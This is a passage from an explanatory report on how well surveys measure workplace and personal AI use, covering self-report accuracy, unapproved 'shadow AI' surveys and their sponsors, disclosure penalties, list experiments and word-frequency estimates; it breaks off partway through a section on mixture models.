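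Yu and colleagues conclude that people "do not realize how much they use AI on simple tasks". The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants did not have to say how much AI they had used. The 33% figure measures a preference. Participants said whether they would rather do a task independently or with the help of an AI model, and they answered without a chatbot in front of them. Someone might sincerely prefer to work independently, then use a chatbot because one is available. That person would have predicted their own behavior poorly but could still know that they had used AI.

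The measure of actual use was also generous, because it included participants who only tried the chatbot out of curiosity or used it to check an answer they already had. Since the two figures come from different groups, they can't show whether any individual was mistaken, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They chose separate groups so that stating a preference would not influence what people did next.

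The result is more useful as a warning about forecasts. An employer who asks staff how often they would use an AI assistant will probably get an underestimate, especially for trivial tasks. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests one reason. People who were required to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone. If using AI once makes people more likely to use it again, someone who imagines each task separately will not account for that effect.

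In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared each person's account of their AI use with their chat history. They recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The participants first picked which of eight roles they used AI for and ranked those roles by frequency. The roles included making a decision for the user, laying out options, judging whether someone had behaved fairly, and editing a draft. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and a language model sorted the messages into the same eight roles or set them aside as irrelevant.

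Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers, so they did better than chance, but not by much. They also apparently overestimated how often they asked for help with their thinking. They ranked asking AI to explain the considerations on different sides of a question second, but it came second to last in the data. They ranked asking AI to make decisions third, but it came first. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote after seeing the share of requests that asked AI what to think or do.

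Part of the disagreement may come from how the language model sorted the messages. Two human experts who checked a sample agreed with the model's sorting in 72% and 74% of cases, and participants may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them. Most participants (92%) agreed that their report was accurate, which is somewhat reassuring, though people tend to accept an official-looking chart about themselves. The 52 participants were also a select group, because 139 people had qualified for the study and most did not finish it.

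A more important limit is that participants ranked kinds of use and did not estimate amounts. Someone could be very bad at judging whether she asks ChatGPT for decisions or for options and still know that she opens it about ten times a day.

The closest evidence on how much people use AI at work comes from Microsoft. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 of the company's product managers between April and June 2025, and 731 let the researchers see automatic records of their activity. Among those who did not manage other people, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. The researchers then compared participants' answers with the number of requests each had made to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

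The rank correlation between how often people reported using AI and how many requests they had in the log was 0.37. A rank correlation compares the order of people on two measures. A value of 1 would mean that people who reported more frequent use always had more requests, and 0 would mean that the answers did not help predict the order. At 0.37, the survey answers can distinguish heavy users from light users on average, but they are a poor guide to any one person's use.

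Bad memory may not be the reason, since even people with perfect memories would not have produced a correlation of 1. The survey covered all generative AI tools, but the log covered only Copilot, so a manager who used another assistant all day could accurately answer "daily" and hardly appear in the log. The survey answers were also coarse. Someone who asks Copilot two questions a day and someone who asks fifty would both answer "daily", but their counts in the log would be far apart.

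Microsoft may also have given its staff a reason to exaggerate, because it makes Copilot and encourages employees to use AI. One manager in the study complained of colleagues "flooding channels with the slightest possible AI experience to appear relevant". A correlation can't reveal this sort of exaggeration, because if everybody had reported twice their real use, the order of the answers would have been the same.

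### From chatbots to embedded features

The participants in all three studies knew they were dealing with AI. They typed requests into a chatbot or assistant, or imagined doing so. Any conclusions from these studies about autocomplete, meeting notes and other embedded AI features are therefore inferences.

Using a chatbot should be easier to remember than seeing a suggestion in Gmail, so if people are vague about requests they wrote themselves, they will probably be even vaguer about words that appeared without their asking.

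But the errors in these studies are not failures to remember how often something happened. Yu and colleagues compared a preference with behavior, and Cheng and colleagues asked for a ranking of rather abstract categories. Some embedded features may be easy to count. A worker who gets an AI summary after every video call can use her calendar to count the summaries. People could also overestimate their use. Someone who sees an AI button in every program might assume that she uses AI all the time, even if she rarely presses one. The studies of chatbots are a good reason to distrust estimates of embedded use, but not to correct them upward by some fixed amount.

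| Study | AI inside other software? | What people reported | What the researchers could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Yes, in six kinds of consumer product | Whether they had used AI in the past week | Their own answers about the products |
| Pew Research Center, browsing data | Yes, search summaries | Nothing | No answers to check, only browsing records |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, on an invented search page | Whether they had seen an AI summary | The page each person saw |
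| Yu and colleagues | No, a chatbot | Whether they would prefer to use AI | What other people did |
| Cheng and colleagues | No, chatbots | Their most common kinds of use | Their own chat histories |
| Ulloa and colleagues | Partly, Copilot | How often they used any generative AI | Their own Copilot requests |

No study has asked workers whether they recognize specific AI features in their work software and checked their answers against logs. The experiment with search summaries comes closest to measuring recognition, but it used an invented page outside work. The Microsoft study used real workers and real logs but did not ask about individual features. The 70% recognition rate in the earlier calculation therefore had to be invented.

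Such a study would be fairly simple. Suppose one week's log shows that the Ohio worker kept 60 of Gmail's suggestions and opened four AI meeting summaries. On Friday, a researcher asks her whether she used any AI that week, then shows her a list of features. For each feature, she says whether she used it, roughly how often, and whether she thinks it is AI. The general question comes first because seeing the list would influence what she counts as AI. The list should also include a feature that her employer has switched off, to identify people who say yes to everything.

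Her answers about the 60 suggestions could be wrong in ways that existing surveys don't distinguish. If she says she never used sentence completion, she didn't notice it or has forgotten. If she says she used it but it isn't AI, she doesn't know that the feature is AI, and her employer could easily tell her. If she says it is AI and she kept about ten suggestions, she recognizes the feature but has misjudged the number, and her employer would do better to check the log than to ask her again.

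The main obstacle is getting access to detailed records, which the software company usually holds and which workers may not want a researcher to see. In the Microsoft survey, 83% of the product managers who responded agreed to share theirs, but they worked for the company that made the product and may have been unusually willing to do so.

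## Use that employers have not approved

The office worker in Ohio who pasted a draft report into her personal ChatGPT account knew she was using AI, but she may not have known whether her employer allowed it. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved. Many workers would therefore have to guess when a survey asks whether they use unapproved AI.

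### Four situations under one label

Whether AI use is unapproved depends on what the employer did, regardless of what the worker intended or later admitted. The pasted report could be unapproved in at least four ways.

When an employee pastes a report into ChatGPT, she may be breaking her employer's rule against public chatbots, or her employer may never have considered ChatGPT. Her employer may also pay for staff ChatGPT accounts while she uses her own out of habit. In that case, it has approved the tool but can't see or delete the report. Or her manager may know what she does and be happy with it, although nobody responsible for approving software has reviewed it.

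An employer who learns that half the staff use unapproved AI can't tell from that figure whether they are breaking a rule or the company has no rule. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a poll of American employees by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site. Only 10% said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI tools. Another 23% said it had no official policy on them, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged their use, which makes it hard to call those tools unapproved.

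Employees can also be wrong about the rules. In 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), a survey report from a maker of password software, 16% of ordinary office workers said their company had no policy on generative AI, and 11% didn't know what the policy was. Among IT and security staff, the figures were 6% and 1%. Unless the IT and security staff worked for companies that were more likely to have a policy, some of the office workers who reported having no policy were wrong.

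Personal accounts on approved tools also make it unclear which use is approved. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft, found that 34% of the employees it surveyed used free versions of tools their company had approved. Many of them could sincerely say that they used approved AI, even if their security department considered that use unapproved.

Use that a manager has consented to is the hardest to classify. In the Cybernews poll, 57% of those who used unapproved tools said that their direct manager knew and supported it. A manager usually can't approve software on the company's behalf, so this use remains unapproved under the definition. But a worker whose manager supports the use has some reason to think that the employer agreed to it.

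### AI features inside approved software

An AI feature that a supplier adds to software the employer approved years ago doesn't fit neatly into any of the four situations. The original approval seems to cover small changes, such as a slightly better spelling corrector, since nobody reviews every bug fix. It less clearly covers an update that starts sending customers' emails to a language model, because the people who approved the product never considered whether it should do that. Such a feature is best treated as AI that nobody has ruled on.

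EIG (2026), a US think tank, warns that surveys of workers may miss such features. 1Password found that 52% of employees had downloaded work apps without approval, but it considers this figure almost certainly too low because people forget about tools that run in a browser, such as the writing assistant Grammarly.

Surveys of unapproved AI mostly cover chatbots and similar tools. Adding embedded features to the same total would not improve it, because nearly everyone at a company that uses Gmail but never reviewed Smart Compose would count as an unapproved user.

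### Why the surveys disagree

In the surveys that companies and news outlets quote most often, the share of workers who use unapproved AI ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. According to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, between a fifth and a third of workers in that survey used AI outside the IT department's influence.

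At the high end, two news stories from June 2026, TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* and Udinmwen's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (2026), reported that about two thirds of office workers had used forbidden AI tools. Both describe the survey in PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), so they do not independently confirm each other. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* gives a higher figure, 71%. In a survey of a narrower group, reported in Zimick's *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (2026), 36% of professionals in corporate tax, legal and compliance departments use AI tools that their organization has not sanctioned.

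| Survey | Date | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 employees in 12 countries, at organizations with 1,000 or more staff | Computers and IT services | Using AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% of workers |
| 1Password | 2025 | 5,200 office workers in six countries, including 1,901 IT and security staff | Password and access software | Ever having used AI apps the company had not purchased or approved | 27% of employees |
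| Thomson Reuters, in Zimick | 2026 | Corporate tax, legal and compliance professionals | Information and software for those professions | Using AI tools the organization had not sanctioned | 36% of these professionals |
| BlackFog | November 2025 | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with more than 500 staff | Software against data theft | Using AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% of respondents |
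| Cybernews | August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Cybersecurity news | Using AI tools the company had not formally approved | 59% of respondents |
| PagerDuty | April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Software for IT operations | Ever having used AI tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% of those who had ever used AI for work |
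| Microsoft | October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Workplace software and AI | Ever having used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% of employees |

Some of the differences come from the period that the question covers. Of Microsoft's respondents, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI at work at some point, and 51% still did so every week. The period doesn't explain everything, though, because 1Password also counted people who had ever used unapproved AI and found only 27%.

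PagerDuty's 66% is a share of the people who had used AI for work, not of everyone in the survey. If 90% of respondents had done so (an invented figure), about 59% of all respondents had used a tool they believed was against policy. PagerDuty's own headline leaves out the restriction to people who had used AI for work, and so does TechRadar, which wrote "two in three office professionals". TechRadar also replaced PagerDuty's "believed" with "knew".

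The wording also plausibly accounts for a large part of the difference. Cybernews counted every tool that a company had not *formally* approved, so its 59% included people whose managers supported what they did. Excluding them leaves 43% of the 59%, or about 25% of employees. That is close to 1Password's figure and inside Lenovo's range, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

The wording of PagerDuty's question makes its result harder to understand. The question was the strictest in the table, since a tool counted only if the worker believed that company policy did not allow it. Forbidden tools are only some of the tools that employers have not approved, so this question should produce one of the lowest figures.

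Another of PagerDuty's results suggests that some respondents were too ready to say yes. Of those who had used tools they thought were against policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. Since 66% of the AI users in the survey had used such tools, this would be nearly a third of all AI users. In WalkMe's survey, only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policy, which is much milder. PagerDuty also found that 87% of office workers believed their leaders trusted them to work out which AI tools suited them. It seems more likely that respondents agreed with whatever statement they were shown than that companies trust their staff this much and also discipline nearly a third of the AI users among them.

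PagerDuty reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. This covers only chance variation in who answered, not errors caused by vague questions or careless answers.

### What the sponsors sell

Almost all the sponsors in the table sell something to employers worried about unapproved AI. Cybernews is only a partial exception, because its press release quoted a product executive from the AI company nexos.ai. The unapproved chatbots also compete with Microsoft's own assistant.

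The sponsors' commercial interest doesn't prove that they inflated the numbers. 1Password has as much to gain from alarm as BlackFog does, and its figure is about half as high. Commercial interest shows more clearly in the presentation. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* has no result that matches its headline. Its text says that "more than 70%" of employees use AI every week and "up to one third" use it beyond the IT department's oversight. The release ends with a pitch for Lenovo's managed security service.

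Sponsors also choose the questions, and a company that sells products for controlling AI use has little reason to ask whether employers would have approved the tools if asked. Comparisons within one of these surveys, such as between Microsoft's 71% and 51%, are more useful than any single figure, because the same people answered both questions and any bias in the sample affects both.

### The "90% of companies" figure

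A 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives a still higher number. According to *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), the report found that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model.

The report drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Even with a random sample, if 47 of the 52 organizations had such employees, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Lichtenberg gives no indication that the sample was random.

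The unit is a bigger problem than the sample size. A company can join the 90% on the strength of a few employees. Suppose that only one worker in twenty uses a personal chatbot, and that each decides independently. In a company of 50 people, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − 0.95^50 = about 92%.

The 90% figure may well be true, and it fits the Australian interviews, in which 26 of 27 organizations reported workers using public chatbots. But the figure would be about as high whether 5% or 60% of workers used personal AI tools. The difference between 90% and 40% also doesn't measure unapproved use, because a company without a subscription may be content for its staff to use free accounts.

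### German workers and the tools they chose

Much better evidence comes from Germany, where researchers surveyed workers about who had introduced the AI they used. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) analyzed the DiWaBe 2.0 survey with funding from the country's labor ministry. The survey team contacted a random sample of 98,049 employees and interviewed 9,835 of them, independently of their employers, between July and December 2024. Only one in ten took part, and people who like technology may have been more willing to do so. The researchers, who had no product to sell, weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, skill level and size of firm.

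The interviewers gave everyone a definition of AI and asked how often they used six kinds of tool at work, including text tools such as ChatGPT and the translator DeepL, and speech tools such as Siri. At least 64% used one of them, if only rarely, and about 20% used AI often or always. The users then named their most important AI tool, and about a third said their employer had formally introduced it.

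Of the 64% of employees who used AI, about a third, or 21% of all employees, mainly used a tool their employer had introduced. The other two thirds, or 43% of all employees, mainly used one they had adopted on their own initiative. Surveys of German firms find that between 10% and 27% use AI. Shares of workers and shares of firms measure different things, but the 21% falls within the firms' range, while the 64% is far above it. German firms may be accurately reporting the AI they introduced and leaving out what employees adopted themselves.

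The German figures measure whether the employer introduced an employee's main AI tool, which is close to measuring approval but not the same. An employer may have told staff that a tool it did not introduce, such as DeepL, was fine, or may have said nothing. The question also covered only the main tool, so an employee who mostly uses the company's assistant but sometimes pastes text into a personal chatbot counts in the employer-led third. Someone whose main tool is her own may also use several that her employer supplied.

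Arntz and colleagues call AI use formal when the employer leads it and informal otherwise. Only 23% of informal users used AI often or always, compared with 45% of formal users. Because there are twice as many informal users, an employer who ignored informal tools would miss two thirds of the people who use AI but only about half of those who use it often.

The groups also use somewhat different tools. More than 80% of both use AI for text, which costs little or nothing to start. About half of formal users report using diagnostic and analytical tools, which employers are more likely to choose, compared with 30% of informal users. The two groups are rather similar in education and age: 36% of informal users and 33% of formal users have a university degree, and their average ages are almost identical. They differ most clearly in where they work, with 32% of informal users in public service,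 compared with 21% of formal users. Public employers seem to introduce AI more slowly than their staff start using it.

After allowing for occupation, industry and many other characteristics, Arntz and colleagues found that formal users were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had any work training in the past year. They were also 3 to 7 points more likely to say that AI assigned their tasks, set their hours or assessed their performance, three practices that are rare in the workforce as a whole. The gains they reported in the speed, quantity and quality of their work were 0.39 to 0.48 points larger on a scale from 0 to 4.

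The differences in training and supervision between formal and informal AI users largely disappeared when the researchers compared people at the same workplace. Employers who introduce AI tend to train people more in general, including those who prefer their own tools. Even among colleagues, though, the two groups differed in how much they used AI and how much they felt it helped. These remaining differences don't prove that an official tool makes people more productive, because an employer may introduce AI first in the jobs where it is most useful, and workers were judging their own productivity.

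The comparison was possible only because some workplaces have both kinds of user, so informal use also occurs where employers provide AI.

### American firms and their workers

In the US Census Bureau's supplement on AI, which firms answered between November 2025 and early 2026, workers used AI at 23% of firms, and 18% of firms used it in a business function. Weighted by number of employees, the figures are 41% and 32%. Bonney and colleagues had answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those asked.

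The share of firms where only the workers use AI is at least 5%, the difference between 23% and 18%. Bonney and colleagues report that some firms use AI in a business function although their workers don't use it for tasks. If that were true of 3% of firms, for example, the share where only the workers use AI would have to be 8% to produce a difference of five points.

These firms are also poor examples of shadow AI in the stronger sense of use hidden from the employer, because someone at the firm told the Census Bureau that the workers used AI. The supplement measures use that the firm has noticed but not made part of how the business runs. Such use will often be something that nobody has ruled on or that a manager tolerates.

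The Census Bureau also asks workers directly. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 55% of workers in a March 2026 household survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Of these, 70% had used it in the last week, or about 39% of all workers.

### Who pays for the tools

Asking workers who pays for an AI service is a promising alternative to asking whether their employer approved it, because they are more likely to know who pays. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, asked this in July 2026 through a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by random sampling. Of 1,103 employed US adults, 469 had used AI for work in the past week. For each AI service, they said whether they mostly used a free plan, a subscription from their employer, a personal subscription, or both kinds of subscription.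 Epoch AI's combined measure counts "both" as employer-provided, so it includes people who also pay for a subscription themselves. The sample is also too small to reveal much about particular occupations, some of which had only about 50 respondents.

Older surveys suggest that many people get AI tools from more than one source. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. IDC (2025), a market research company, found in an April 2025 survey that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work and another 17% used tools they paid for themselves.

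IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes a survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their roles, but only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employers. IBM presents this as evidence of how common shadow AI is. But the 22% also excludes people who use both the company's assistant and a free chatbot with their employer's approval, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers use unapproved tools.

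Whether a company pays for a tool does not establish whether it has approved it. An employer can approve a free tool, and a team can charge a subscription to the company without asking the IT department.

### How much of the gap is an artifact

In late 2025, 18% of American firms and 41% of American workers reported using AI. Allen makes the best case against treating this difference as a measure of what employers don't know. The figures are less far apart than they look, because most people work for large firms. In a survey of senior executives, firms with 54% of the labor force used large language models, so all the workers who used generative AI could, in principle, have been at those firms. Allen concludes that shadow AI is unlikely to be a major reason for the differences between surveys any more, though it may still be a real problem for organizations.

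*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers' reports of AI use in 2024 with the share of enterprises using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country in Europe. The correlation is 0.86, so workers tend to report more AI use in the industries and countries where more firms do. But the correlation does not show whether workers and firms report the same amount of use. It could be just as high if workers everywhere reported three times as much use as firms.

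Weighting removes most of the American gap, but probably not all of it. The Census Bureau's two surveys allow a rough check. Firms that reported AI use by their workers account for 41% of employment, while 39% of workers said they had used AI in the last week. If the firms' answers were complete, about 94% of the employees at those firms would have to have used AI in the last week, including cleaners, drivers and warehouse staff. Much more likely, many users work for firms that reported no such use or didn't know.

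The check is only rough. The household survey took place a few months later, prompted people with a list of tasks, and could include government employees, whom the business survey leaves out. The executives' figure also reduces the discrepancy. If Allen's 41% of workers all worked at firms that account for 54% of employment, about three quarters of the staff there would have to use generative AI, which still sounds high but isn't absurd. The number of workers whose employers don't know about their AI use is therefore probably well above zero, but much smaller than the gap between 18% and 41% suggests.

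This objection applies less to the German result, because that result doesn't depend on comparing workers with firms. The same people, given the same definition of AI, reported both that they used it and who had introduced their main tool. A broad definition could inflate the 64%, and it could also affect the one third if people counted Siri as their own tool. But it can't easily explain why so many people who named ChatGPT or a similar tool as their most important had not received it from their employer. The result describes 2024, and employers have bought a lot of AI since then, so the share of main tools introduced by employers may well be higher now.

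It is unclear whether those employers would have objected. DiWaBe 2.0 is linked to a survey of the same workplaces, which could have been ideal for comparing what workers used with what their employers had approved. But the employers answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the questions were mainly about investment during the pandemic.

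## Use that people do not declare

The German workers who named the AI tools they had adopted themselves told an interviewer, which is less risky than telling a manager, a client or a reader. Some people who know they used AI don't disclose it because they expect others to think less of them. Others don't mention it because nobody asked, or because the use seems too minor, such as fixing two commas with ChatGPT.

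### What an admission costs

People who expect others to think less of them for using AI are often right. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether admitting AI use lowers trust in people in various jobs. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports some results from their 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked it.

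Percentages like these depend on the scale that participants use, so researchers often report an effect size called *d* instead. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) describes a follow-up in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Some were told that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the others saw no mention of AI. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the informed group and 2.81 in the uninformed group, a *d* of 0.46. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the uninformed group would trust him more than one from the informed group about 63% of the time.

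The effect is noticeable, but with 94 participants the true *d* could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.9. A dismissal letter is also an unflattering example of AI use.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, compared how people expect to be judged for using AI at work with how others judge them. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In one, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone how they had done the task. In another, 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less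 competent and less diligent than both other groups, so the lower ratings were not just a reaction to getting help.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) used a stricter test than ratings, which are free to give. It let 491 people in the UK spend their own money to reduce a stranger's bonus. Each stranger had earned £1 by correctly counting emojis in five pictures, and some strangers had used AI to help. Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus when the stranger had no access to AI, and 36% when the stranger had used it for all five pictures.

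Some of the strangers had reported their own AI use, and participants saw only the report. Those who reported using AI for every picture lost 32% of the bonus, and those who reported no use lost 11.5%. Someone who had used AI throughout could therefore reduce their loss by about 21 percentage points by lying. Participants apparently suspected such lying, because they punished a claim of no use slightly more than observed non-use, which cost 9.7%. Counting emojis is an odd task on which to judge AI use, since it requires only effort. Nobody in the experiment had the option of saying nothing about their AI use, which is what most people would do at work.

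Not disclosing AI use is usually safe. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes experiments in which readers disliked messages they knew came from AI but rarely suspected it when nobody told them. The danger is exposure, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use than when the user admits it. Suppose that admitting it lowers trust by ten points and being exposed lowers it by twenty. A worker who cares only about trust does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above one half, and for an ordinary email the chance is far lower.

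### Judges who use AI themselves

The penalty for using AI depends a good deal on who is judging. In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The overall effect size (*d*) was 0.31, but it was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and only 0.02 among those who had. The penalty was also larger for women and older workers.

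Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested for the penalty that Acar and colleagues found. They ran the study at Microsoft, where 98% of the participating engineers used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels showing the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by a *d* of 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in Acar and colleagues' study. The same engineers did rate identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior author's work.

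Some engineers may have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether people had noticed it. Reviewers' comments mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases where the label said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 where it said the author had not, so at least a few reviewers read it. If some engineers missed the label, a real penalty would look smaller. But the result also agrees with the near-zero penalty among AI adopters in the earlier study. It agrees too with the experiments by Reif and colleagues, in which managers who used AI more often tended to prefer job candidates who used it daily.

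Familiarity doesn't always remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found it weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers persistently marked down creative writing if they believed AI had helped with it. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors, and doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent. That effect was stronger among younger participants, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty will disappear as a generation used to AI grows up.

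The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. When Reif and colleagues described a job that plainly suited AI, such as sending personalized emails, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better qualified. An engineer at Microsoft therefore has little reason to hide AI use in code, while a doctor or a novelist has a fairly good reason to hide theirs.

### Asking about other people

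An anonymous survey should remove most of these risks, but people may still not answer truthfully. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why people give a respectable answer instead of a true one. They may fear a material penalty such as losing a job, care what others think, or not want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity helps with the first two if people believe their answers are anonymous, but not with the third. The effect can be large. In a study of business tax evasion in Uganda, 85% of evaders denied it.

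One way to estimate undeclared AI use is to ask people about their peers. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. According to the university's account of the study, the two figures should on average describe the same population, because every student who answered is also one of the peers. If students are franker about each other than about themselves, the 30-point gap measures how much they underreport their own use.

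But students may not know what their peers do. A chatbot open on a laptop in the library is easier to notice than a student who isn't using one. The Hechinger Report compares the result to surveys of drinking, drugs and casual sex, in which students often overestimate how much their peers do these things. If they make the same mistake about AI, the true figure could be 60%, with no underreporting.

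The survey's wording could also produce a gap by itself. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students said they believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and all 338 students could have correctly said so. The University of Chicago instead describes questions about how *frequently* students and their peers used AI, which would make the comparison fairer. The 90% figure is safest to use as evidence that students regard AI use as normal.

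The researchers also asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Most cited shame or fear of seeming unable to do the work, although one thought a small group of heavy users made everyone assume the rest were using AI too. These answers make shame a believable motive, but they don't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from shame and how much from overestimating other students' use. *Stuck in a Spiral (2026)*, based on interviews with 19 computing students, likewise found that students chose whom to tell about their AI use.

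By contrast, *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses (2025)*, a small pilot study, concludes that students are not shy about admitting to cheating with AI. More than a quarter admitted it in an anonymous survey, though only one of the 15 students invited to an interview accepted. Anonymity seems to have helped, but the survey can't show how many other students cheated without admitting it.

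### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit something without anyone, even the researcher, knowing who admitted it. Suppose an employer surveys 1,000 workers. Half see three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home on Monday" and "I ate lunch at my desk yesterday". The other half see the same three plus a fourth, "I used AI last week without telling my manager". Each worker reports only *how many* of the statements are true.

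If the average is 1.5 in the group with three statements and 1.9 in the group with four, the estimate is

1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should contribute 1.5 to the average in both groups. The remaining 0.4 per person must come from the fourth statement, so about 40% of workers used AI without telling their manager. The employer learns the share but can't tell which workers are in it.

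The price is precision. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = about 0.12.

The true share could reasonably be anywhere from 28% to 52%. If the employer asked all 1,000 workers directly and 40% said yes, the margin of error would be about 3 points. To reach that margin, the list experiment would need about 17,000 people, which is more than most employers have.

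*Hidden Topics (2026)* sets out two assumptions behind the method: people count truthfully, and adding the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the others. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because a worker for whom all four statements are true, including the sensitive one, reveals this by answering "four".

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with Prolific participants. They asked 504 people directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 people each counted the true statements on two lists, one of which, chosen at random, included the statement about AI. This gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a range of 9.7% to 18.7%. The three-point difference is well within the margin of error,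 so the indirect method did not clearly uncover any hidden use.

The same researchers studied a separate group of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched the times of chats with the times of studies and had a language model read the overlapping messages. They found that 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study.

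The 14.2% and the 68.4% come from different people, and about 63% of the people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the donors, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the survey should have found about 43%, which is still three times the list estimate. Forgetting and classification errors could explain the difference without any lying. The donors had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and they had used ChatGPT for only 1% of them. Someone who asked it one question during one study two years ago could easily have forgotten. The language model also had many chances to misclassify a conversation, and a single error was enough to count a person as having used AI. But the 68.4% could also be too low, because three quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have.

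List experiments and similar methods sometimes fail to improve accuracy, according to a review by Bursztyn and colleagues of studies that compared people's answers with individual records. The unusual format can confuse people or alert them that the subject is sensitive. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions (2020)* adds that people may still misreport and that the groups may not be truly random. List experiments also can't reveal AI use that people don't recognize.

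### Estimating AI use from words

Researchers can examine finished work instead of asking people whether they used AI. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". If these words suddenly become more common in a large collection of texts, AI probably helped to write some of them.

A mixture model turns that increase into a percentage. If *a* is the share of texts written with AI, then

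observed text = (1 − *a*) × human text + *a* × AI text.

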